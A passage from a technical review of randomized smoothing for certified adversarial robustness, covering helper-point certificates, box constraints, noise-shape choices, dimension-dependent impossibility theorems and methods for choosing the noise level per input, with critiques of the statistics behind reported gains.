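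These three radii are within the limit on how fast a radius can change, but they are also impossible with exact probabilities. Let q(t) be the probability that a noisy copy centred at position t on the line does not get the winning class. For Gaussian noise, q(t)·exp(t²/2σ²) is a weighted sum of exponentials in t, so its logarithm is convex and its value at x is at most the weighted average of its values at the two helpers. Substituting q = Φ(−r/σ) into this inequality shows that R cannot exceed r₁ if both helpers have radii of at least r₁, because Φ(−u)·exp(u²/2) falls as u grows.

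A real gain therefore requires one helper with a smaller radius than the input. With a flat boundary, the helpers have radii r₁ + d₂ and r₁ − d₃, and the formula returns exactly r₁. In the slab example, where r₁ = 1.69 and R* = 2.00, helpers half a unit to either side each have a radius of 1.45, and together they certify a radius of only 1.36.

Combining certificates gives a larger radius for some base classifiers. Let σ = 1, and let the base classifier return class B in a slab between distances 1.9 and 2.5 from x, and class A elsewhere. The smoothed classifier returns A everywhere, so R* is infinite, while the ordinary certificate is 2.005. A helper point one unit closer to the slab has a radius of 1.189, and one a unit further away has a radius of 2.941. Together they certify a radius of 2.008 around x, a gain of about 0.2%.

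In principle, enough helpers would remove all the information loss, since every point where class A has more than half the votes lies inside its own certified ball. But adding only a third helper would not increase the certified radius, because that helper would have to cover the entire ring. Cullen and colleagues argue that the number of balls needed to cover the ring grows exponentially with the dimension, and they use only two helpers.

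### Searching for helpers

The search starts with a trial point x′ at x. At each step, it classifies N noisy copies of x′, computes the certified radius at x′, and subtracts the distance from x′ to x. It keeps the largest result and moves x′ in the direction that increases the result fastest, with a step length based on how the gradient changed since the previous step. If x′ leaves the class, the search steps back. After finding the first helper, it looks for the second on the line through x and x₂, on the opposite side of x from x₂.

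One version of the search estimates the gradient from the votes, as gradient certificates do. The other replaces each vote with a Gumbel-softmax, a smooth random approximation to a choice among classes, and differentiates through the network. The second version found larger radii but took longer.

A search over M points requires M × N passes through the network instead of N. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, computing the ordinary certificate took 0.12 seconds per image with 1,000 copies. The search for one helper took 1.13 seconds with the vote-based gradient and 2.87 with the Gumbel-softmax. Adding the second helper raised these times to 5.61 and 7.95 seconds.

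The search also raises the risk of error, because each certificate may be too large with probability α, and the largest of M certificates may be too large with probability up to Mα. The Bonferroni correction gives each certificate an error rate of α/M, and as Delattre and colleagues note, it remains valid when the estimates depend on one another. Cullen and colleagues do not describe dividing α this way, which would matter at their sample sizes. If 700 of 1,000 copies vote for the winner and α = 0.001, the certified radius is 0.394σ. Dividing α among ten points reduces it to 0.368σ, a loss of 7%.

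A less demanding safeguard is to use the search only to choose a helper, then compute the final certificate from fresh noisy copies of that helper. Only that certificate then needs a confidence limit. If the user also wants to fall back on the input's own ball, each of the two certificates gets half of α. Cullen and colleagues suggest saving time by reusing copies from one step to the next, but this makes the statistics harder because the same votes would be used to select a helper and to certify it.

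### The reported gains

Cullen and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, with a ResNet-18 network trained on noisy images. They used 1,500 copies per point for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. On Tiny-ImageNet the method enlarged the certified radius of more than 80% of images, by about 5% on average at σ = 0.5. The median percentage gain rose roughly in proportion to σ. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 with MACER, certified accuracy at a given radius rose by about 4 percentage points.

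Sampling error is the most likely source of most of this improvement, since exact helper balls could not have produced it. With 1,000 copies and p_A = 0.7, one standard error in the vote share changes the certified radius by about 0.04σ, or 10% of its value. The largest of five independent estimates at the same point would be about 12% larger on average than a single estimate. The share of improved images is no better evidence of a real effect, because the largest of four new estimates would exceed the original 80% of the time even if the true radius were the same.

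The experiments fit this explanation. Percentage gains were larger with more noise and on harder data sets, both of which lower p_A and so make the radius smaller relative to its sampling error. On MNIST at noise levels below 0.5, the search could not improve most images. The votes there are often nearly unanimous, so the radius at x is already close to the maximum that the number of copies allows. A helper's radius has the same maximum, and the distance d must be subtracted from it.

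Cullen and colleagues interpret the MACER result differently. They suggest that this training smooths the classifier around each input, so that the certificates of nearby points can improve the input's own certificate more. But r₂ − d cannot exceed r₁, however smooth the classifier is.

Selecting the largest estimate leaves the reported radii unproven at the stated error rate, but they may still be correct. The optimal radius R* is often well above the certificate, so a radius that is 5% too large for that error rate may still be smaller than R*.

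The same computation would increase the certified radius more if it were used to sample at the input itself. The fastest search takes about nine times as long as the ordinary certificate, which is enough time to classify about 9,000 copies of x. If 70% of them vote for the winner, the certified radius rises from 0.394σ to 0.481σ, a gain of 22% that requires no correction for multiple certificates.

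Later work does not always distinguish the method from the ordinary certificate. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, lists the method among the certificates based on worst-case classifiers but gives the ordinary formula for their radius.

### The edge of the input space

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the valid images fill a box, and a system can reject anything outside it. The relevant distance is then the distance to the nearest valid image where the answer changes, which is at least R* and can be much larger. In this setting, a helper ball can increase the certified radius even when the probabilities are exact and the boundary is flat.

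The input's own certified ball has the same radius in every direction, so the certificate does not show whether the closest possible adversarial example lies inside or outside the box of valid inputs. A nearby point's ball is not centred on the input, so the part of its boundary closest to the input lies in a known direction. If that part is outside the box, no valid attack can use it.

Consider an image with two pixels, x = (0.1, 0.5), and a flat boundary where the first pixel equals −0.1. The certified radius at x is 0.2. A helper point at (0.3, 0.5) has a certified radius of 0.4. The point on the surface of the helper's certified ball closest to x is (−0.1, 0.5), which is not a valid image because pixel values can't be negative. The closest valid points on that surface are (0, 0.5 ± 0.265), which are 0.28 from x, so the usable radius at x rises from 0.2 to 0.28.

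In general, let t and t₂ be the distances of x and the helper from the face of the box, and let e be the distance between the two points measured parallel to it. The usable radius r̂ satisfies

r̂² = t² + (√(r₂² − t₂²) − e)².

This formula holds only when the weak spot lies beyond the face. Cullen and colleagues' printed version takes the largest value over all coordinates in which the helper's ball reaches the nearer face, which can overstate the radius. For example, with x = (0.45, 0.8) and a helper at (0.55, 0.8) of radius 0.4, the weak spot is (0.15, 0.8), a valid image 0.30 from x. The ball also reaches the face where the second pixel equals 1, and the printed formula gives 0.317 for that face, which is more than 0.30. If the experiments used this formula unchanged, some of the gains attributed to the box are invalid.

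The valid gain from one face is also tiny for most images. It is at most about du²/2, where d is the distance from the helper to x and u is the component of the unit vector from the helper to x along that one pixel. If the direction is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, u² is 1/3,072 and the gain is less than a six-thousandth of d. The gain is noticeable only if the direction is concentrated in a few pixels.

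Using all the faces together would help more, especially for images such as MNIST digits, where most pixels are already black. Suppose that the direction points out of the box at some black pixels, and that its components there make up half of its squared length. A helper 0.2 away with a radius of 0.8 would then certify a radius of 0.65 instead of 0.60.

*Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) uses the box without any helper. It derives new certificate formulas for perturbations measured by the ℓ1 distance and reports significantly larger certified radii with the same classifiers and noise. The formulas do not cover the ℓ2 distance.

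A system can also use the box of valid images to restrict the noise. Unlike filtering by confidence, keeping only the noisy copies that fall in a fixed convex set leaves the ordinary radius valid, as Khilji and colleagues prove. The box is convex, so the system can count votes only from noisy images inside it and still use the ordinary formula. Restricting the noise changes the smoothed classifier and its optimal radius. The certificate grows only if the winning class gets a larger share of the votes under the restricted noise.

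## Changing the noise distribution and the limits set by dimension

Keeping only the noisy copies that fall inside the box of valid images changes the noise distribution, and therefore the smoothed classifier. All the remaining techniques also change both. The optimal radius R* changes too, so a larger certified radius no longer shows that the gap between it and R* has narrowed.

A new noise distribution also needs its own proof, because σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is a formula for Gaussian noise. The formula still holds when the Gaussian noise is restricted to a convex set, but it can fail on a non-convex one. In an example from Khilji and colleagues, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.15 is restricted to an L-shaped region, and the winning class has 52.7% of the votes. The formula gives a radius of 0.0103, but the other class wins at a distance of 0.01.

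Noise distributions other than the Gaussian may suit perturbations that are not measured by ℓ2 distance, and they may also give larger certified ℓ2 radii.

### Matching the noise to the norm

Uniform noise over a shape illustrates why the measure of distance matters. A perturbation shifts the shape, so the noise no longer covers part of the original region and covers an equal volume outside it. In the worst case, the base classifier returns the winning class throughout the part no longer covered and another class throughout the newly covered part. The winning class's probability then falls by the fraction of the shifted shape that lies outside the original region. A good shape keeps this fraction small for every perturbation the attacker may use.

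Take a cube that extends a distance a either side of the input in each coordinate. If the perturbation changes coordinate i by vᵢ, the old and new cubes share a fraction ∏(1 − |vᵢ|/2a) of their volume, so the new ground is at most Σ|vᵢ|/2a. That sum is the ℓ1 distance. The winner keeps its majority as long as the ℓ1 distance is below

2a(p_A − 1/2),

whatever the dimension.

Uniform noise on a cube is a poor choice for ℓ2 perturbations. Take the case of 3,072 dimensions, noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.1σ. If the perturbation changes a single coordinate, 2.9% of the shifted cube lies outside the original cube, compared with 4.0% for a ball. If it is spread evenly over all coordinates, the share rises to 80% for the cube but stays at 4.0% for the ball.

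Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, found the best noise shape for each norm. Among all shapes of equal volume, the one that loses least to a small perturbation is the Wulff crystal, known in physics as the shape that minimizes a crystal's surface energy. It is a cube for ℓ1 perturbations and a ball for ℓ2 perturbations. For ℓ∞ perturbations, measured by the largest change in any coordinate, it is a rhombus in two dimensions, a rhombic dodecahedron in three, and a polytope too complex to sample from in thousands of dimensions. In high dimension, a ball, unlike a cube, approximates that polytope well.

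The optimality theorem for general noise covers only inputs with p_A just above one half. The next table shows how much this limit matters for ℓ1 perturbations by comparing certified radii, in multiples of σ, for three kinds of noise with the same standard deviation. It assumes p_A is known exactly. Laplace noise, whose density falls exponentially with the ℓ1 distance, was the earlier choice for this norm.

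| p_A | Uniform (cube) | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| 0.99 | 1.70 | 2.33 | 2.77 |
| 0.999 | 1.73 | 3.09 | 4.39 |

Uniform noise gives the largest certified radius up to a p_A of about 0.93, but not above that, because its radius can never exceed a. A developer can avoid needing a higher p_A by using more noise. To certify an ℓ1 radius of 1 with σ = 1, uniform noise needs a p_A of 0.79, Gaussian noise 0.84 and Laplace noise 0.88.

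In experiments by Yang and colleagues, uniform noise performed much better than the other kinds. They trained a network for each kind and level of noise and used the best level at each ℓ1 radius.

| Data set | Noise | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Laplace | 48% | 40% | 26% | 14% |
| ImageNet | Uniform | 55% | 49% | 42% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 3% |
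| CIFAR-10 | Uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 18% |

Other noise with cubical symmetry matched these figures but did not exceed them. Training that rewards consistent outputs under noise raised the ImageNet figure at radius 4.0 from 25% to 39%, but this gain did not come from the noise distribution.

For ℓ2 perturbations, Yang and colleagues tried several spherically symmetric distributions, and none beat the Gaussian. Spherical noise did better than cubical noise against ℓ∞ perturbations, as the theory predicts.

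### The thin-shell argument against Gaussian noise

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, came to a different view of the ℓ2 case. They treat certification as an optimization over functions: of all functions f with values between 0 and 1 that average p_A under the original noise, find the one with the lowest average under the shifted noise. Let π₀ be the density of the noise around x, π_δ the density around x + δ, and λ any number that is not negative. Then

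∫ f π_δ = λp_A − ∫ f (λπ₀ − π_δ) ≥ λp_A − ∫ (λπ₀ − π_δ)₊,

where the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. The inequality holds because f is at most 1 where the bracket is positive and at least 0 where it is negative. The certificate uses the λ that makes the right-hand side largest, and it succeeds if the result exceeds one half for every permitted δ.

With Gaussian noise this reproduces σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and with Laplace noise it reproduces the known ℓ1 formula. With uniform noise and λ = 1, the last integral is the fraction of the shifted cube that lies outside the original, which gives the formula for the cube. The framework therefore certifies no larger radius from p_A than the Neyman–Pearson lemma does, but it works for noise that has no convenient formula. One can estimate the integral by sampling the noise, without running the network, and then search over the single number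 λ.

It also separates two requirements for the noise. The first term, λp_A, is large if the base classifier is usually right on noisy copies, which favours noise close to the input. The second term is small if shifting the noise barely changes its density, which favours widely spread noise.

Zhang and colleagues argue that Gaussian noise balances these demands badly because of the thin shell in which nearly all of it lies in high dimension. The density of the noise's length r is proportional to r^(d−1) exp(−r²/2σ²), and the first factor produces the shell. For a CIFAR-10 image, the length is 55.4σ with a standard deviation of only 0.7σ, so the network almost never receives a copy close to the original. Their remedy is to cancel part of the first factor with noise whose density is proportional to

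‖z‖^(−k) exp(−‖z‖²/2σ²).

Raising k brings the noise closer to the input without narrowing the spread of its lengths, whereas lowering σ narrows it.

For ℓ2 perturbations, certified accuracy rose by one to three percentage points. On ImageNet, it rose from 37% to 39% at radius 1.0 and from 19% to 21% at radius 2.0. These comparisons used the same networks, which Cohen and colleagues had trained on Gaussian noise. An analogous change to Laplace noise gave 30% certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 2.0, below the 42% that Yang and colleagues reached with uniform noise.

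The small ℓ2 gain may come from testing each network at what are effectively more noise levels, rather than from escaping the thin shell. With k = 1,000 and d = 3,072, the typical length of the noise falls from 55.4σ to 45.5σ, but the standard deviation of the length is still 0.7σ, so the shell is as thin as before. In high dimension, the likelihood ratio and the certificate are therefore almost the same as for Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.82σ. Trying more values of k then amounts to trying more values of σ, which would by itself raise the best result at each radius. This fits the finding of Yang and colleagues, whose spherical distributions included this family.

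The shell disappears only when k is close to d, as in the generalized Gaussian noise that Li and colleagues used for double sampling. With that noise, the certificate from p_A alone covered fewer ImageNet images at radii 1.0 and 2.0 than Cohen and colleagues' certificate did with ordinary Gaussian noise. The comparison is rough because the networks differed, but it gives no sign that spreading out the noise lengths helps unless the proof also uses a second measurement.

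### From an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius

Most work on adversarial attacks limits the ℓ∞ distance. An attacker may typically change every value in the image by up to 8 or 16 of the 255 brightness steps. A perturbation that changes all d values by r has an ℓ2 length of r√d, so an ℓ2 radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only

R/√d.

For Gaussian noise this conversion is tight, because the worst-case half-space can face a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, and the smoothed classifier's prediction then changes at exactly this distance.

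A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 and √d = 55.4, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.018, or 4.6 brightness steps. An ImageNet input has d = 150,528 and √d = 388, so the same ℓ2 radius gives 0.0026, about two thirds of one step, which is too small a change for ordinary image files to represent.

Covering changes of up to eight steps out of 255 in every pixel value requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. Since the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 noisy copies is 3.81σ, the ImageNet radius needs a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

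The same reasoning applies to other norms. The ℓp distance is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute coordinate changes, each raised to the power p. For p above 2, the largest ℓ2 length of a vector in a d-dimensional ℓp ball of radius r is r·d^(1/2 − 1/p), so when Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius of R, it also certifies an ℓp radius of R·d^(1/p − 1/2).

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give similarly natural guarantees for other norms. Zhang and colleagues improved the ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10 with noise that puts more weight towards the corners of the ℓ∞ ball, where all coordinates change by the same amount. Certified accuracy at eight steps rose from 25% to 32%, but they obtained no useful ℓ∞ certificates on ImageNet.

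### The impossibility theorems

Several theorems show that no choice of noise removes the dependence on dimension. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, consider noise that guarantees an ℓp radius r for every possible base classifier whenever the winner leads the runner-up by more than m. They prove that for p ≥ 2 the average variance per coordinate must be at least

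r² d^(1 − 2/p) (1 − m) / (800 m²).

For the guarantee to hold, shifting the noise by any permitted perturbation must change the probability of every region by at most m. If the shift has length t, then no interval of length t in that direction can contain more than a fraction m of the noise's probability, so the noise must spread over a distance of roughly t/m. Blum and colleagues find at least d/2 perpendicular directions in which the ℓp ball allows shifts of length r·d^(1/2 − 1/p), and they add the required variances using Pythagoras' theorem.

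The constant is very conservative. For eight brightness steps on ImageNet and a lead of 0.5, the theorem requires a standard deviation of at least 0.61, while Gaussian noise would need 18 with two classes. Yang and colleagues point out that a need for large noise is only indirect evidence that smoothing fails, because the theorem does not rule out that a classifier could stay accurate under it.

Two other papers bound the radius for particular families of noise. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020), by Kumar and colleagues, proves that for a wide class of distributions that draw the noise independently for each coordinate, the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks in proportion to d^(1/p − 1/2) when p is above 2, where d is the input dimension. Hayes (2020), in *Extensions and Limitations of Randomized Smoothing for Robustness Guarantees*, found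 that the radius vanishes as p increases, though Ettedgui and colleagues describe Hayes's bound as loose.

Yang and colleagues proved the most general version, which even allows the noise to differ arbitrarily from one input to the next. They impose two conditions:

- If a class has at least 1/2 + s of the votes at an input, it must keep at least half of them at every point within distance ε, whatever the base classifier.
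- For any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier must have vote shares that differ by at least a fixed amount, so that the noise does not make distant inputs indistinguishable.

If s is small enough compared with that fixed amount, ε can be at most a constant times the smaller of 1 and d^(1/p − 1/2). The proof uses cotype, a property of a norm that limits how closely distances between probability distributions can match distances between inputs. Gaussian noise reaches the limit up to a constant factor for every p, so better noise for ℓ∞ perturbations can improve the constant but not the dependence on d.

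For ℓ2 perturbations this limit does not shrink with dimension. Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, in *Completing the Picture* (2021), nevertheless derive an ℓ2 bound with a factor of 1/√d, for all continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin:

R < (5/√d) · ρ,

where ρ is the radius of a ball that holds very slightly more than p_A of the noise. The factor is easy to misread. Gaussian noise has a typical length of σ√d, so ρ grows with √d and the bound stays near 5σ in every dimension. The certifiable radius shrinks only if the total length of the noise is held fixed while the dimension grows.

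Wu and colleagues derive this bound by constructing one bad base classifier with the measured p_A. The bound therefore limits the radius that can be certified from p_A alone, not the optimal radius of the actual smoothed classifier. They found only a small gap between their bounds and certified radii on real data, so existing formulas already use most of the information in p_A.

### How far the theorems apply to images

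The second condition of Yang and colleagues is more demanding than it looks for the ℓ∞ distance. Two images that differ only in one pixel, black in one and white in the other, are 1 apart, so the noise must not hide that difference, even though an image classifier rarely needs to detect it.

Replacing each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image with a 7 × 7 block of identical pixels raises d to 150,528. A network that averages each block reduces the noise sevenfold, so it can tolerate σ = 7 as well as the original network tolerated σ = 1. The certified ℓ2 radius becomes seven times as large, and the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. This is consistent with the theorem, because noise at σ = 7 hides single-pixel differences.

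Real photographs are less redundant than this. In the Gaussian baselines that Zhang and colleagues report, certified accuracy is 19% at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0 on ImageNet and 17% at 1.25 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet radius is only 1.6 times as large, far short of seven times, though ImageNet's task is also harder because it has a hundred times as many classes. In practice, ℓ∞ radii shrink on larger images.

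### What the theorems leave open

The theorems concern certificates that must hold for every base classifier with the measured p_A. They set no upper limit on R*, and a certificate that uses more information can exceed their bounds. Yang and colleagues make this point and add that certificates designed for many classes might also exceed the bounds, since their theorem covers only two classes. Mohapatra and colleagues reach the same conclusion about using more information from their proof that all the derivatives of the vote share at one point determine it everywhere. Ettedgui and colleagues reach it from their proof that a certificate using enough noise distributions can approach the perfect one.

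For ℓ∞ perturbations, the certified radius can be far below the optimal one even when the decision boundary is flat. With σ = 1 and p_A = 0.9545 on a CIFAR-10 image, the certified ℓ2 radius is 1.69 and the certified ℓ∞ radius is 0.030. If the boundary is a hyperplane that depends on only one pixel value, the prediction changes only when that value moves by 1.69, so the optimal ℓ∞ radius is 55 times the certified one. But if the hyperplane's normal points in a random direction, the optimal ℓ∞ radius is about 0.038, which is 25% more than the certified radius.

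The reply proves that larger certificates are possible when R* is large, but it doesn't establish that real classifiers resemble the first case or that R* is large for accurate classifiers on photographs. For ℓ2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, the attacks by Cullen and colleagues suggest that R* is often not large.

Methods that collect the extra information are also far from practical in their full form. Yang and colleagues mention a 2019 method by Dvijotham and colleagues that measures many properties of the base classifier but is 100 times slower than computing certificates from p_A. Mohapatra and colleagues improved ℓ∞ certificates on CIFAR-10 by measuring the gradient, but no one has used such measurements to certify a radius of eight brightness steps for a useful share of ImageNet.

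## Choosing the noise level for each input

Randomized smoothing normally uses the same noise level σ for every input, although inputs lie at very different distances from the decision boundary. Input-dependent methods choose σ separately for each input. Their reported radii assume that every perturbed version of an input gets the same σ as the original, but choosing σ per input does not alone ensure this.

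### How the certified radius depends on σ

For one input and a fixed base classifier, the certified radius is a function of the noise level:

R(σ) = σΦ⁻¹(p_A(σ)).

More noise increases the first factor and usually reduces the second. If the boundary is flat and at distance b, then p_A = Φ(b/σ), so the two effects cancel and R equals b at every noise level. If the winning region is a slab and the input is midway between its two faces, each at distance b, then p_A = 2Φ(b/σ) − 1. In that case R is close to b at low noise, falls steadily as σ grows, and reaches zero at σ = 1.48b, where half of the noisy copies land outside the slab. If p_A were known exactly, the best noise level for a slab would be as close to zero as possible.

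Sampling changes this because a radius certified from 100,000 copies can't exceed 3.81σ. The table gives certified radii for b = 2, assuming the vote share equals p_A.

| σ | Flat boundary, exact p_A | Flat boundary, 100,000 copies | Slab, exact p_A | Slab, 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.95 | 1.98 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.83 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 1.69 | 1.67 |
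| 2 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.96 | none | none |

With 100,000 copies, the slab's certified radius peaks at 1.82 near σ = 0.6, and the peak exists only because of the sampling ceiling. The σ at the peak is proportional to b, so an input twice as far from the boundary needs twice as much noise. Too much noise also widens the gap between the certified radius and the optimal radius R*. At σ = 0.6, R* is 2.00 and the certified radius is 91% of it. At σ = 2, R* is 1.87 and the certified radius is half of it.

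In real networks, small pockets of another class near the input can make the certified radius rise with σ even when the probabilities are exact. Suppose class B fills the half-space beyond distance 2 and also a thin layer on the opposite side, between 0.50 and 0.51 from the input. The exact certified radius is then 0.52 at σ = 0.1, 1.29 at σ = 0.5 and 1.94 at σ = 1. At all three noise levels the smoothed classifier returns class A even inside the layer, so R* stays at about 2.00. The low-noise certificate is small because it depends only on the class probabilities, which would be the same if the thin layer were replaced by a flat boundary nearby.

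The best noise level for an input also depends on how far each class extends. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, describe how bounded class regions shrink as σ grows, while unbounded ones expand. An input in an unbounded region may have no optimal noise level. In the earlier example, where class B fills only a slab between 1.9 and 2.5 from the input, the exact certified radius rises from 2.0 at σ = 1 to 19.9 at σ = 10 and keeps growing.

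The curve also depends on the noise used in training. Developers usually train the base classifier at one noise level. In *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024) expect such a network to work best with similar noise at test time, so they trained another network on noise levels drawn at random between 0 and 1. In one of their tests of accuracy with and without attacks, this network could replace every network trained specifically for a level of 0.37 or above.

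In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) found the noise level σ that gave the largest certified radius for each CIFAR-10 test image. They used a base classifier by Carlini and colleagues in which a diffusion model removes the noise before a second network classifies the image. Their histogram of the best σ runs from 0.125 to 1.0, and no single level is best for most images. The denoiser can handle many noise levels, so training at one level is unlikely to be the main cause of this spread.

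With this base classifier, any fixed σ is a compromise. At σ = 0.25, the classifier labelled 86.6% of unperturbed images correctly but certified none at radius 1.0. At σ = 1, it labelled only 48.0% correctly but certified 19.3% at that radius. Sun and colleagues also plot the full curve for five images. They use the plots to criticize a method by Jeong and Shin that picks the largest σ at which an image can still be certified, because that σ often lies well past the curve's peak.

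### Searching by gradient ascent

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, look for the peak by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves σ a short way in the direction that increases the radius. The search starts at the noise level used in training and aims to maximize the two-probability formula for the class that the smoothed classifier returns at that level. If the class were not fixed, the search could increase the radius by moving to a σ at which a wrong class wins by a wide margin.

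The search uses the network's scores because a count of votes has no useful gradient. Each noisy copy has the form x + σε, where ε is standard normal noise. The distribution of ε doesn't depend on σ, so the search can differentiate the scores with respect to σ directly through the network, which gives a steadier estimate of the gradient. Each step uses one noisy copy, or eight for networks trained with MACER.

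This procedure takes little compute but is imprecise. With one noisy copy per step, the search in effect averages Φ⁻¹ of individual scores, while the certificate applies Φ⁻¹ to the share of votes, so the two can peak at different noise levels. The published algorithm also picks the leading class again at every step instead of keeping the original one, so σ can move to a level where another class leads. This may be one reason accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images fell from 79.9% to 77.2%.

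The search often changed σ substantially, for example from 0.5 to 0.368 for one image and from 0.25 to 0.423 for another. Without retraining, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 40.1% to 47.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.0% to 53.6% on ImageNet. Training each image at its own σ raised these figures further, to 50.4% and 58.4%. The approach also works for uniform noise and ℓ1 perturbations, where it raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 from 75% to 82%. Alfarra and colleagues found that more search steps gave better results, especially at large radii.

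### Searching by repeated halving

Gradient ascent can stop at a lower peak if the curve has several. Kung and Chen (2024), in *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing using Quasiconcave Optimization*, assume that the curve rises to a single peak and then falls. Formally, they assume that R is strictly quasiconcave, which means that the radius at any σ between two others is larger than the smaller of the radii at those two. Concavity, which they say gradient ascent relies on, is stricter because the slope must also keep decreasing along the whole curve.

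The slope is

R′(σ) = Φ⁻¹(p_A) + σ · dΦ⁻¹(p_A)/dσ,

so the radius grows as long as a 1% increase in σ lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by less than 1%. At low noise, nearly all copies stay in the winning region and Φ⁻¹(p_A) barely changes. At higher noise, other classes gain votes quickly and the radius falls.

To test the assumption, Kung and Chen computed certified radii at about 20 noise levels for each image, with 100,000 copies at each level. The table gives the share of images whose curves passed each test.

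| Data set | Training σ | Concave | Quasiconcave |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 16% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 7% | 98% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0% | 93% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0% | 90% |

The true shares may be lower, since the test misses any dip between two neighbouring levels, or higher, since sampling error can make a quasiconcave curve appear to fail. The samples were also small; the second row, for example, covers 164 images, of which three failed. Kung and Chen suggest that quasiconcavity is less common on ImageNet because its many classes and dimensions produce more complex boundaries.

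If a curve has one peak, the sign of the slope shows on which side of the current σ the peak lies. The search, called QCRS, uses this to halve the range of candidate levels repeatedly. At each step it takes the midpoint and estimates the radius at σ + 0.05 and σ − 0.05. If the radius is larger at the higher level, it keeps the upper half of the range, and otherwise the lower half. If every sign is correct, then after t steps the search is within

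(σ_max − σ_min)/2ᵗ

of the best level. Six steps locate the peak to within 0.006 in a range from 0.12 to 0.50. Kung and Chen found that the sign hardly ever changed once they used more than 500 copies per estimate, so six steps need about 6,000 copies, 6% of the usual 100,000. At the end, QCRS compares the level it has found with the training level and keeps the better one.

Using so few copies shifts the apparent peak upwards, because 500 copies can certify a radius of at most 2.2σ. In the slab example, the search would settle near σ = 0.8, where 100,000 copies certify a radius of 1.77 instead of the best possible 1.82. A more serious problem affects images that are certifiable only at low noise. When both estimated radii are zero, the printed algorithm alternates direction, moving down the first time and up the next. An image with no certificate at the first two midpoints therefore loses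 the lowest quarter of the range, which may be the only part where a certificate was possible.

QCRS still produced large gains. On CIFAR-10, it raised the average certified radius (ACR) from 0.270 to 0.400 for a network trained with σ = 0.12, from 0.429 to 0.509 with σ = 0.25, and from 0.538 to 0.658 with σ = 0.5. On ImageNet, it raised the ACR from 0.477 to 0.541 with σ = 0.25 and from 0.733 to 0.805 with σ = 0.5. Certification on CIFAR-10 took 7% longer. Kung and Chen attribute most of the improvement to the sampling ceiling. This explanation fits the large gain at σ = 0.12, where the ceiling limits every radius to 0.46.

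They also ran gradient ascent on the same three CIFAR-10 networks. It took 14% longer than ordinary certification and reached ACRs of only 0.310, 0.448 and 0.540. The number of steps may explain why it did so much worse than in the original experiments.

The best noise level also differed between classes. For a network trained with σ = 0.5, it averaged 0.36 for cats and deer but 0.84 for cars. Kung and Chen suspect that "cars" is the unbounded class, whose certified radii keep growing as σ increases.

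### Why certification needs fresh noisy copies

Both searches only choose σ, and the certificate is then computed from a new set of noisy copies. As with helper balls, reporting the largest radius from the search's own votes would favour noise levels at which the winning class happened to get more votes than expected. With 20 levels and an error rate of 0.1% at each, the resulting certificate could be invalid with a probability of up to 2%.

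If the radius is certified on fresh noisy copies, a bad search for the noise level can make it smaller but not invalid. The alternative is to divide the error rate among the 20 noise levels. This lowers the largest radius that can be certified only from 3.81σ to 3.72σ, but it requires a full sample of 100,000 copies at every level.

The final comparison in QCRS, between the new noise level and the training level, needs the same care. Using the search copies to choose between them does not raise the error rate, but computing both full certificates and returning the larger one could double it. Kung and Chen probably used the search copies, since their reported overhead is 7% and a second full certificate would have doubled the running time.

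### Letting a network propose the noise level

A search has to start again for every image. Variational smoothing, the method of Hase and colleagues, instead trains a second network, the selector, to propose σ from the image. The selector learns to minimize

(1 − λ) · L + λ · d [ ½(σ/σ_t)² − ½ − ln(σ/σ_t) ],

where L is the classification error of the averaged scores over noisy copies, measured by cross-entropy, and d is the input dimension. On its own, L would push σ towards low values, because images are easier to classify with less noise. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the proposed noise and Gaussian noise at a target level σ_t. It pulls σ towards the target, which Hase and colleagues set to twice the training level. They vary the weight λ at random during training and give it to the selector as an input, so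 that users can adjust the balance later without retraining.

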